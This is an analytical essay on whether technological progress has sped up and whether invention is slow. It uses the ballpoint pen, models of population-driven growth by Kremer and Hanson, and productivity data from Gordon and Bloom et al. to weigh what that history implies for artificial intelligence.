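# The pace of technological progress, the slowness of invention, and what they imply for AI

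## The two claims and the dates in the life of an invention

Writers on the history of technology often make two claims about its speed. One is that technology now advances faster than in the past. The other is that invention is slow and inefficient, in that people often take decades or centuries to build something they already had the knowledge and materials to build. Photography is the standard example of the second claim, because the historian Helmut Gernsheim thought it a mystery that nobody had invented it sooner.

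The first claim is about a rate, the amount by which technology improves per year on some measure. The second is about a delay, the time between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it. The second claim has no single author, and people defend versions of very different strength. The weak version is that some famous inventions came late, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong version is that late invention is common, and that the usual reason is that nobody had tried, rather than that a material or a scientific fact was missing. If that is right, then at any time, including now, people could build or find a great many new things with what already exists. Only the strong version has much bearing on the future, so it is the one worth testing.

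The two claims can both be true at once. Suppose that new opportunities open at a rate of *a* per year, and that each unused one has a chance λ per year of being taken up (the invention rate). With *N* opportunities unused, people make λ*N* inventions a year, so *N* changes by *a* − λ*N* a year. It settles at *N* = *a*/λ, where people make *a* inventions a year and the average opportunity waits 1/λ years.

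Suppose ten new opportunities appear each year and the invention rate is 1%. A thousand opportunities then lie unused, people make ten inventions a year, and the average wait is a century. If those figures rise to a hundred new opportunities a year and an invention rate of 2%, then once the number of unused opportunities settles again, people make ten times as many inventions a year and the average wait is half as long, but five thousand opportunities lie unused.

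Real technologies are less tidy than this because they build on one another. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* says that inventions always descend from something earlier, and often they combine existing components. So when people overlook one opportunity, they also delay whatever depends on it, and a low invention rate probably slows the arrival of new opportunities too. Still, evidence that progress has sped up doesn't show that people make good use of what they have, and long waits don't prove that progress is slow.

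People draw opposite conclusions about artificial intelligence from the same history. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks takes it as a reason to expect slow gains. He estimates that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically needs twenty years or more to scale up, and that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each needed over fifty years of deployment. The opposite argument is that if people have left many opportunities unused, a machine that searches more widely than people do might take up many of them quickly. Judging between the two requires knowing how long each stage in the life of an invention took.

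### Five dates

A technology has no single date of birth. Five dates are worth keeping apart:

1. The first idea, when somebody describes or sketches the thing.
2. The feasibility date, the earliest date at which a capable team could have built a working example with the knowledge and materials of its time.
3. The invention, which is the first working example, whether or not it was any use.
4. The practical version, the first one good and cheap enough for people to use it for its purpose.
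5. Wide use, when the thing has become common among the people it was meant for.

The waiting time is the number of years from the feasibility date to the invention. An invention's prehistory consists of the ideas, partial devices and failed attempts that came before it. The first idea may come centuries before the feasibility date or long after it. Diffusion is the spread of a practical technology through firms, households and countries. The adoption lag is the number of years between an invention and its use in a particular country or industry.

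Four of these dates mark events that happened and may have been recorded. The feasibility date is much easier to get wrong because it is a judgement about something that could have happened but didn't. Jason Crawford gives an example in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress. He had described the bicycle's earliest ancestor, a two-wheeler without pedals, as a machine of wood with iron tyres. Both technologies are ancient, so his description implied that the ancients could have built one. Nick Szabo then pointed out to him that the machine reportedly ran on brass ball bearings, a much newer technology, and that without them there might have been too much friction. Overlooking a single part can make a feasibility date wrong by a very long time. Crawford says that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier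 has to go through every part, material and manufacturing process and rule out each one as the obstacle.

The definition also leaves out the market. According to Crawford (2022), an invention will not happen unless it is technically possible and there is a market for it. The feasibility date depends only on the first condition. If a capable team could have built a device that nobody would have bought, the device was feasible, and the lack of buyers is one possible explanation for the wait.

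### The ballpoint pen

The ballpoint pen shows how much depends on the choice of date. John Loud of Weymouth, Massachusetts, applied for a patent on one in February 1888 and received it that October. His specification, which Google Patents reproduces, describes a tube of ink with a narrowed mouth. A ball sits in the mouth with about a third of its diameter sticking out, and a spring presses it against the rim. When the user pushes the ball against a surface, the spring yields and ink runs out around the ball. Loud wrote that he had used three smaller balls as a bearing behind the large one, which suggests that he had built the pen.

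He meant it for wood, coarse wrapping paper and other rough surfaces on which an ordinary pen was useless, and it was too crude for letters. The flow of ink and the width of the line depended on how much play the ball had in its socket, which is a poor way to control a thin liquid. A ballpoint leaks and smears if the socket is too loose or the ink too thin, and no ink reaches the paper if the socket is too tight or the ink too thick. Van Vechten Riesberg patented another ball pen in 1916, but nobody exploited either design commercially, according to *#236 Birome Ballpoint Pen Collection*, a page by the American engineering society ASME.

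Laszlo Biro, a Hungarian newspaper editor, started by noticing that newspaper ink dried fast and did not smudge, but was too thick to flow through an ordinary nib. With help from his brother, who knew some chemistry, he put a thick ink behind a ball, and he patented the pen in Hungary in 1938. It went on sale in 1944.

Even that pen was far from finished. According to IPWatchdog's *The Evolution of Modern Ballpoint Pen* (2014), the first model relied on gravity, so the user had to hold it perfectly upright (much the same was true of Loud's pen), and only a later model drew ink to the tip by capillary action. Time magazine credits the 1938 design with capillary action, so it is unclear how usable the earliest Biro pen was. It was good enough for the Royal Air Force, which ordered 30,000 because fountain pens worked badly at altitude. In October 1945 a New York department store sold thousands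 of a rival pen within days, at around $10 each. These pens leaked, and the price fell, by some accounts to as little as 19 cents. Patrick Frawley, whose company dates from 1949, sold a pen with ink that washed out of clothes, which his salesmen demonstrated by scribbling on store buyers' shirts. Marcel Bich's cheap mass-produced pen followed in the early 1950s. According to ACM Ubiquity's *ballpoint pen extraordinary ordinary things*, ballpoints became common in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

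So was the ballpoint slow? The answer depends on which dates one subtracts.

| Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Loud's patent, 1888 | Biro's patent, 1938 | 50 |
| Loud's patent, 1888 | First sale of Biro's pen, 1944 | 56 |
| Biro's patent, 1938 | First sale of Biro's pen, 1944 | 6 |
| Biro's patent, 1938 | Wide use, about 1950 | about 12 |

None of these intervals is the waiting time, since none starts from a feasibility date. For a pen that marks boxes, that date is 1888 or earlier. For a pen that writes letters, it is hard to fix. Printers were using thick, quick-drying ink before Biro borrowed the idea, which suggests an early date. But the ball and socket have to fit very closely, which suggests a later one. Even China, which made most of the world's ballpoints, imported the tips until a Chinese steelmaker mastered them in 2016. Biro may have been nearly as early as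 anyone could have been if precision was the binding constraint (the missing thing that held the pen back longest), but decades late if it was the ink.

The same problem affects statistics. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, listed the years from invention to first commercial use for 35 products and processes, and found an average of 13.6. He gave the ballpoint six years, from Biro in 1938 to the sale of 1944. Counting from Loud would make it 56 years, tied with the gyrocompass as the second slowest of the 35, and would raise the average to about 15. Enos had a reason to leave Loud out, since he defined an invention as the earliest conception of a product "in substantially its commercial form". But he dated the fluorescent lamp from 1859, 79 years before anyone sold one, and the 1859 apparatus was probably no closer to the commercial lamp than Loud's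 pen was to Biro's. Without the lamp, the average drops to 11.6. Enos warned that the individual dates might not be wholly accurate, and anyone who quotes an average from such a list should repeat the warning.

### Two ways of being slow

People sometimes express the second claim by saying that humanity has plenty of ideas but is slow to implement them. This can mean two things.

The slowness of invention can mean that people are slow to turn known ingredients into a working device, so the delay comes before the invention. The flying shuttle, which carries the thread across a loom without the weaver passing it by hand, dates from 1733, though weaving is old enough to appear in the Old Testament. The historian Anton Howes, cited by the columnist Tim Harford in a piece excerpted on kottke.org under the title *Ideas Behind Their Time*, notes that the shuttle required no new materials, special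 skill or science.

It can also mean that people are slow to take up a device that already works. Brooks gives the example of Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991. A copy cost nothing to make, and within five years every graduate student in computer science had heard of it, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Firms delayed because they did not want to change their working practices, and some preferred to see how others got on first.

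The ballpoint was perhaps slow to be invented, but it was certainly quick to spread, since customers bought it in the thousands as soon as they could get it. The two delays also have different causes. Someone good at spotting what the existing parts could do will shorten the first delay but may do nothing for the second, which depends on factories, prices and habits.

The period between the first working example and the practical version doesn't clearly belong to either invention or adoption. Brooks saw a talk in 1987 that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Decades later, Waymo, the leading American operator, holds a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco. Much of the time in between was spent making the technology good enough for practical use.

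Crawford would count that stretch as part of invention. In his view, to invent something is to invent a practical version of it, and anything less is a demo or a prototype. By this standard, Loud did not invent the ballpoint, but Edison's laboratory did invent the light bulb, because the bulbs others had made before cost too much or burned out too soon. The steam-driven spinning ball that Hero described in antiquity was not a steam engine in the modern sense. Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque.

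Dating an invention from its first practical version is reasonable, since a device that nobody can use changes very little. But practicality is a matter of degree and depends on the buyer. Biro's pen was practical for an air force navigator in 1944, for someone who didn't want ink on their shirt around 1949, and for a schoolchild only once it was cheap. The first working example is easier to date and doesn't require a judgment about usefulness. Because that standard counts Hero's toy as an invention, the date of the practical version must always be given as well.

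### Ahead of, of, and behind their time

In *Ideas Behind Their Time* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok sorted ideas by their timing into three classes, which are easy to restate in terms of the five dates.

An idea is ahead of its time when somebody has it long before the feasibility date. Tabarrok's examples are Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter and the analytical engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century and never finished. Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that people can often foresee a technology long before it works, but that exactly when it will work is too hard to predict, and that those who launch too soon fail.

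An idea is of its time when the invention follows soon after the feasibility date. Often several people then have the idea at about the same time, as happened with calculus and the theory of evolution. According to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

Ideas behind their time are those people could have had, or acted on, much earlier. One of Tabarrok's examples is experimental economics, which he says Adam Smith could have started but which took off only in the 1960s. Another is the randomised trial, which he can imagine a student of Aristotle proposing. A third is the film effect in which the camera seems to circle a frozen moment, which needs only several cameras that fire together. The blog Isegoria tests for such ideas by asking whether a time traveller could introduce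 them without first building dozens of other technologies. Arabic numerals would pass this test in ancient Rome, but a helicopter would fail it.

An idea can be both ahead of its time and behind it, because the two classes compare different pairs of dates. Whether it was ahead depends on the gap between the first idea and the feasibility date, and whether it was behind depends on the gap between the feasibility date and the invention. People might imagine a technology for centuries before anyone could build it, then neglect it for decades afterwards.

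There is also no agreed number of years after which an invention counts as behind its time rather than of its time. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two*, Tabarrok puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, once engines were light enough for their power, and regards the Wright brothers' 1903 flight as only just behind that date. Crawford finds a gap of a decade or more between an enabling technology and a commercial release unsurprising, and allows two or three decades when the enabler is a scientific discovery. By these standards, only a gap of several decades supports the second claim, and Tabarrok now thinks that most useful technologies arrive fairly soon after they become possible.

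The way people write history also biases any count of late inventions. In the *Invention* chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, David Edgerton complains that there is no history of invention as such, only histories of some of the inventions that later succeeded. Those histories leave out opportunities that nobody has taken up yet, so a count drawn from them will make waits look shorter than they are. Lists of striking cases make waits look longer. The Roots of Progress keeps one that includes the bicycle, the threshing machine and the optical telegraph, each chosen because somebody already suspected it was late.

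## Progress before 1800 compared with progress since

Lists of inventions are also the most familiar evidence that technology has sped up. Max Roser drew a well-known timeline for Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). It starts with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and spirals outwards, with each turn covering 200,000 years. Twelve turns, or 2.4 million years, pass before anyone controls fire. To fit in agriculture, writing and the wheel, Roser had to unroll the spiral and give the last 12,000 years more room. He places the three several thousand years apart, although archaeologists usually date both writing and the wheel to the fourth millennium BC. He stretched the line again at 1800, because inventions come much closer together from then on. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and people landed on the moon 66 years later.

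If the chart's timeline were evenly spaced, almost everything on it would sit at the far right. But people who compile lists of inventions know more about recent ones and are more likely to include them.

### Why the stone age was slow

The researcher Katja Grace has asked why invention was so slow in the Stone Age. Her possible explanations include small populations, poor records, weak communication and a lack of spare wealth. Poor records are the explanation to check first, because if the records are bad enough, invention may only appear to have been slow.

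The records of early technology are certainly poor. Roser's date for stone tools rests on cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia, and his date for fire rests on burned bone and plant ash from one South African cave. Archaeologists could still find older traces of either. Most of what people made from wood, hide and fibre has rotted. In the podcast interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian describes graves about 32,000 years old at Sungir, north-east of Moscow. The dead wore clothes sewn with thousands of drilled beads, and beside them lay mammoth tusks straightened into rods 20 feet long. Morris says that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, archaeologists would assume they held a great chief and his family. The practice stops at Sungir after a few such burials. We know of it only because people buried these objects and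 because ivory and bone last.

Recent inventions are also counted in finer detail than early ones. Roser's line for communication lists writing, paper, the printing press, the telegraph, the telephone, the radio, the internet and the smartphone, so five of its eight entries come after 1800. Agriculture is a single entry, although it required domesticating many plants and animals and developing tools to work the land. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, published on Roots of Progress, Crawford lists looms, ploughs, watermills, glass-blowing, pulleys, cannon and credit from the supposedly empty centuries between the first farms and the first factories.

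But these biases probably can't explain the whole pattern. Even if a thousand inventions as important as fire were made between the first stone tools and the first hearths and left no trace, they would have come only once every 2,400 years on average. After 1800, several of the inventions on Roser's chart arrived within a single lifetime.

Measuring the tools themselves avoids having to decide what counts as an invention. Crawford cites a study of how much cutting edge a toolmaker got from each gram of stone. Some of the oldest techniques gave 10 millimetres and some of the most advanced gave 25. That is a 2.5-fold increase in about three million years, so one doubling took over two million years. Cutting edge per gram leaves out a lot, such as handles and bows.

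Crawford also quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer that doesn't depend on early records. If income per head was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at 2% a year for the previous thousand years, annual income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent, too little for anyone to survive on. Income must therefore have grown much more slowly for most of that time.

So the slowness was real, and Grace's other three explanations for it are weak communication, lack of wealth and a small population. Weak communication is easy to believe. Crawford points out that stone-age people had no writing and no cities, so an idea lasted only if parents or elders taught it, and it spread mainly as the descendants of those who knew it multiplied. He thinks people probably invented better tools many times and lost them when a tribe died out or failed to teach its children. Lack of wealth is plausible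 for much the same period, since people living close to subsistence have little time or material to risk on experiments. Both also held back inventions long after the stone age. Of the three, only the small population lets us estimate how slow progress should have been, and that takes a few added assumptions.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a model in which population size determines how fast technology improves.

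The first is production, which depends on the level of technology *A*, the number of people *n* and the amount of land. Land doesn't grow, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. With land set to 1, output is *A* × *n*^α, where α is less than 1.

The second is an assumption, going back to Thomas Malthus, that population rises whenever income per head is above subsistence and falls whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer people. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people.

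The third part is invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of the size of the population, and an idea takes no more work to find if a million people will use it than if ten will. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate of technology.

Putting the parts together, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas feed more people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself:

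d*n*/d*t* = *k* *n*²

Here *k* combines how inventive people are with how many extra people each improvement can feed. In ordinary exponential growth the right-hand side would be *k* *n*, and every doubling would take the same time. With the square, dividing both sides by *n*² and integrating from a starting population *n*₀ gives

*n*(*t*) = *n*₀ / (1 − *k* *n*₀ *t*)

Population reaches 2*n*₀ after 1/(2*k* *n*₀) years. Each later doubling starts from twice as many people as the one before, so it takes half as long. Since a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one, infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(*k* *n*₀) years, and at that date the formula gives an infinite population. The curve is a hyperbola, so people call this hyperbolic growth.

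Kremer estimated *k* from 37 world population figures from one million BC to the late twentieth century. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of about 0.524 percentage points in the annual population growth rate. At that value of *k*, population takes 95 years to grow from one billion to two, 48 years from two to four, 24 years from four to eight, and 12 years from eight to sixteen.

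We can also check how well the model fits by counting person-years (one person living for one year). If the growth rate is always *k* *n*, every doubling should take the same number of person-years, about 130 billion. The table shows the counts calculated from Kremer's population figures, assuming that population grew steadily between his dates.

| Period | Doublings of population | Calendar years per doubling | Person-years per doubling |
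|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 5.0 | about 198,000 | about 180 billion |
| 10,000 BC to 1800 | 7.8 | about 1,500 | about 100 billion |
| 1800 to 1990 | 2.6 | about 74 | about 140 billion |

The calendar time per doubling fell by a factor of more than two thousand, while the person-years per doubling stayed within a factor of two. If these figures are anywhere near right, the small population is enough to explain why progress was slow in the stone age, and there is no need to assume that people then were bad at inventing. The first row is the least certain, because it depends on guesses about how many people were alive hundreds of thousands of years ago.

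Kremer also looked for places that differed in size and could not share ideas. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked fire-making, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would rank in order of size by chance one time in 24.

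That is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could farm, as well as in size. The model also doesn't fit the numbers very well. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a *k* more than six times as large as the one he got from world population. Even then, the model predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while the estimate he used was 0.36.

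### Where the model fails

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) had already fitted the same curve, a hyperbola, to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The typical error was 7%, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They noted that Napoleon, using the figures available to him, could have predicted this date to within 30 years. Their formula implies more than 60 billion people in 2024, about eight times the real number.

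For a while, population grew quite close to the pace predicted by Kremer's schedule. It took about 110 years to go from one billion to two, compared with a predicted 95, and about 44 years to go from two billion to four, compared with a predicted 48. The next doubling should have taken 24 years but took nearly 50. The growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell.

Kremer argues that population growth slowed because of prosperity rather than famine, as the Malthusian part of the model stopped applying. At low incomes, people who become better off have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. Once technology was improving faster than population could keep up, income rose and population growth eventually slowed. He includes this change in a fuller version of the model.

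The link from people to ideas also looks weaker than the simple model requires. As Kremer reports, the economist Charles Jones pointed out that total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, grew at a steady or falling rate after the Second World War. World population was rising throughout, so in the simple model that growth should have sped up. Jones suggested that existing technology helps people find new ideas less than the simple model assumes. Kremer shows that this weaker assumption is still compatible with the long acceleration before. (Economists still disagree about whether progress has sped up or slowed since 1870.)

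### A curve or a few steps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the same history without continuous acceleration. He models the size of the world economy over two million years as a sum of terms, each with its own fixed doubling time. One term dominates for a long period, until a faster-growing one overtakes it.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest term |
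|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

An economy's growth can speed up sharply without any sudden event. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of an economy that doubles every 860 years, and the sector doubles every 15 years. After a century, the sector is still less than a tenth of the economy, and overall growth has only begun to look unusual. Within another sixty years or so, it is more than half. Hanson thinks something like this happened when farming overtook hunting, because the two competed for the same land and labour.

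The change to industry fits the idea of an abrupt step much less well. Hanson suspects that the 58-year term is needed only because the change was too gradual for a plain sum of modes to describe. The version he prefers lets the modes reinforce one another and needs only three, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. In this version, the change from hunting to farming is sharp, but the change to industry is so slow that industry does not overtake the older mode until 2020.

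Hanson's four-exponential model missed the data by 1.8% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors Hanson's model, since four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A better test is to fit the model to part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest. Using only data up to 1900, his four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, and the economy grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth.

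He also used the spacing of past modes to guess at the next one, in which the economy might double every couple of weeks. He guessed that the change would come within about a century. The estimate is very weak because it is based on only two or three earlier transitions, and he found that his method was less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

### How far to trust the early figures

To tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps, we need to know how fast population and output grew between about 10,000 BC and 1800, and the figures for most of that time are partly guesses. In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an imaginary ancient Egyptian economist plots the falling doubling times of the economy and finds that they point to infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. A real Egyptian would have needed much better data than anyone has now to do this. Ben Garfinkel (2020),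 in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before.

Errors in such figures can change whether growth appears to accelerate. Kremer estimates the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these numbers, growth averaged 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% a year afterwards, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, 50% higher than Kremer's estimate, growth averaged 0.042% before and 0.034% after, and there was no acceleration. An error of that size is entirely possible.

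The datasets share sources, so having several of them adds less support than it appears to. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published the population estimates that Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 1900. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used history of the world economy draws heavily on the same estimates for the period before 1500. Hanson's output figures come mostly from the economist Brad De Long, who estimated earlier income per head from the rate of population growth. The output data for the period before the nineteenth century are therefore largely derived from the population data. De Long warns on Equitable Growth that population estimates can agree with one another without being correct.

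Kremer had anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If a historian puts the population too low at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, so low population appears to go with fast growth, the opposite of what the model predicts. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones had assumed population jumped after each great invention and then levelled off, so their guesses were not biased towards his curve. Both points are fair and make it less likely that his result is an artefact, but they can't make up for the information missing from the early figures.

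Garfinkel tested the shape of the growth curve by letting the growth rate vary with population raised to some power, where 0 means steady exponential growth and 1 means Kremer's hyperbola. Using Kremer's complete record, which includes the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, he estimated a power near 1. Using only figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but allows either steady growth or a milder acceleration. He puts little weight even on this result because he doesn't trust the data. He concludes that a single change in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

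In a reply in the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them should mostly return people to their earlier beliefs. He prefers continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation, because it needs fewer assumptions than separate steps and because growth after 1500, where the data are better, looks much more like a curve than like a switch from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like a curve. One cause of the transition may have been a one-time event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which helped raise population in the Old World. He also thinks that foraging, farming and industrial societies grow so differently that a single equation for all of them would be surprising.

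Neither of them doubts that growth is far faster now than it was before 1500, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats this as undisputed. Garfinkel's criticism mainly weakens the case that the increase follows a regular law, and therefore the case for projecting future growth from a curve that runs back through the stone age.

The shape of past growth also matters for the claim that invention is slow. If the number of people set the pace, then stone-age people took up their opportunities about as well as anyone since, and progress was slow because there were very few of them. If growth came in steps, farming societies spent thousands of years growing far more slowly than industrial ones later did, which raises the question of whether somebody could have started industry much sooner. Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches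 a certain size, density or level of technology, in which case industry could not have started earlier.

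## Whether progress has sped up or slowed since 1870

Technology can be advancing faster than it did in one past period and more slowly than it did in another. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon 2018) cites an estimate that income per head in Britain grew by 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, a rate that doubles it in about 350 years. American output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970, which doubles it in 25 years, and by 0.97% a year between 2006 and 2016, which doubles it in 72. On these figures, growth in the decade to 2016 was about five times as fast as in the centuries before 1700 and about a third as fast as in the middle of the twentieth century.

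The comparison with 1700 is a little unfair, because output per hour is not the same as income per head. American output per person grew by only 0.35% a year from 2006 to 2016, not far above the old British rate. Output per hour grew by 0.97% a year, and the difference comes from people working fewer hours, largely because the population was ageing. Retirement lowers output per person even if technology has not slowed, so economists who want to measure technology look at output per hour or total factor productivity.

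### Gordon's special century

In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), written for general readers, Gordon argues that American life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In 1870, households lived with hard manual labour, dark evenings and isolation, and life expectancy at birth was 45. By 1970, they had electric light, appliances, cars and colour television, and life expectancy at birth was 72. Gordon attributes the change to a cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine.

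Since 1970, he says, most advances have come in entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions have improved more slowly. In offices, for example, clerks retyped documents on electric typewriters in 1970 and had flat screens and web-connected computers by 2005, but he saw little change in the decade after that. A Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown also finds progress concentrated in a small part of the economy. The industries that make information technology produce only 2.5% of American output, yet they account for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the slowdown of the 1970s.

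Gordon estimates that growth by subtracting the contributions of better education and extra capital from the growth of output per hour. He treats the rest as the best available proxy for innovation. Daily Quiddity's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) reproduces his estimates for the United States. The last column adds the doubling time to these estimates.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year | Years to double at that rate |
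|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

Gordon's exact figures vary from one account to another. In a talk that MarketWatch reported, he put the growth rate for 1920 to 1970 at 2.03%, but he described the same pattern of fast growth until 1970, then a slump, a short revival and another slump.

Productivity growth before 1920 does not fit well with the idea of a special century that began in 1870. According to Gordon's *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), output per hour grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920 and by 1.62% a year from 1970 to 2014. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast from 1920 to 1970 as in either of those periods. So for at least three decades of Gordon's special century, productivity grew about as slowly as it has since 1970, and recent decades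 show no slowdown compared with the years around 1900.

The likely reason is that productivity rises when people put a technology to use, which can be decades after its invention. Electric light and the petrol engine date from the 1870s and 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came after 1920. Gordon's numbers are therefore better evidence of when technology changed the economy than of when people were most inventive. They also allow some hope that digital inventions will raise productivity later. Gordon doubts this because he thinks the gain from digital technology came between 1994 and 2004 and is over.

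He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. He averaged the growth rates of 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, which gives 1.38%, and subtracted 0.18 points because education is improving more slowly. He left out 1994–2004, when output per hour grew by 2.26% a year, because he thought such growth was unlikely to recur. The forecast depends less on this omission than on the assumption that the 25 years after 2015 will resemble the 45 years before it. Including the omitted decade raises the forecast only to about 1.4%, still half the rate of 1920–1970.

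All of these numbers are percentages. In absolute terms, American output per hour rose faster after 1970 than it had on average in the fifty years before. If output per hour in 1920 is set at 100, Gordon's growth rates take it to about 400 in 1970, 750 in 2006 and 825 in 2016. The average gain was about 6 units a year before 1970, 10 from 1970 to 2006, and 8 after that. People who say that technology is accelerating often have absolute gains in mind, and anything that grows by a steady percentage accelerates in that sense. Hyperbolic growth of the kind Kremer modelled needs a rising percentage growth rate, which the American figures since 1970 do not show.

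### Two sleepers

The physicist Tom Murphy offers a test that needs no statistics. In his 2015 Do the Math essay *You Call this Progress?*, he imagines one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015, and asks which of them has more trouble making sense of what they see when they wake.

Murphy thinks the sleeper from 1885 would obviously find more that was unfamiliar than the sleeper from 1950. The first would never have come across a car, an aeroplane, a radio, a television, an electric cooker, radar or an atomic bomb. The second would recognise most of the objects in a house of 2015, and would see a mobile phone as a telephone without a cord and a computer as a television that responds to its user. Only satellite navigation, he says, would seem like magic, as it does to many people now.

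He goes further, claiming with some admitted exaggeration that no major new invention has appeared since his birth in 1970. He concedes that computers, the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation have transformed life, but he counts them as refinements. Computers already communicated over local networks before 1970, and satellite navigation improved on LORAN, an older system that also worked by timing radio signals. Solar, wind, geothermal and nuclear power had all been shown to work by then. He is less sure about medicine, where he lists several new vaccines and admits he is no expert.

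The argument depends heavily on what counts as a "refinement." By the same standard, a car is a carriage with an engine, and a person from 1885 knew both. Television would be a refinement of the telegraph, which already sent signals over long distances. If Murphy applied this standard to his earlier sleeper, that person would find far fewer things magical in 1950, though flight and nuclear weapons would probably still be among them.

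The test also favours visible technology. A sleeper would see a fridge in the kitchen, but wouldn't notice that the adults in the house had survived diseases that would have killed them in 1950, or that the phone gives access to most of the world's published knowledge. Still, Murphy's conclusion agrees with Gordon's account of where the changes since 1970 have and haven't come, and it doesn't depend on any price index. The conclusion is weaker now than when he wrote it, because a sleeper who woke in 2026 would meet machines that hold a conversation, unlike anything in a house of 1950.

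### Eighteen times the researchers

Murphy mentions in passing that spending on medical research has soared, so that progress per dollar must be falling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this kind of decline across a range of industries. They start from an equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, since they define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The important question is how the two terms on the right change over time. In many economic models research productivity is assumed to be constant. A fixed number of researchers can then keep technology growing at 2% a year for ever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate.

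Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with a college degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. If a shortage of talent leads firms to hire less able researchers at lower pay, those researchers count for less.

Computer chips are the clearest case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is steady growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If the 1971 number is one unit, research productivity fell from 35% growth per unit in 1971 to 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9%, in 2014. This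 is an average fall of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years. The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same title and gives the increase in researchers as "more than 18 times".

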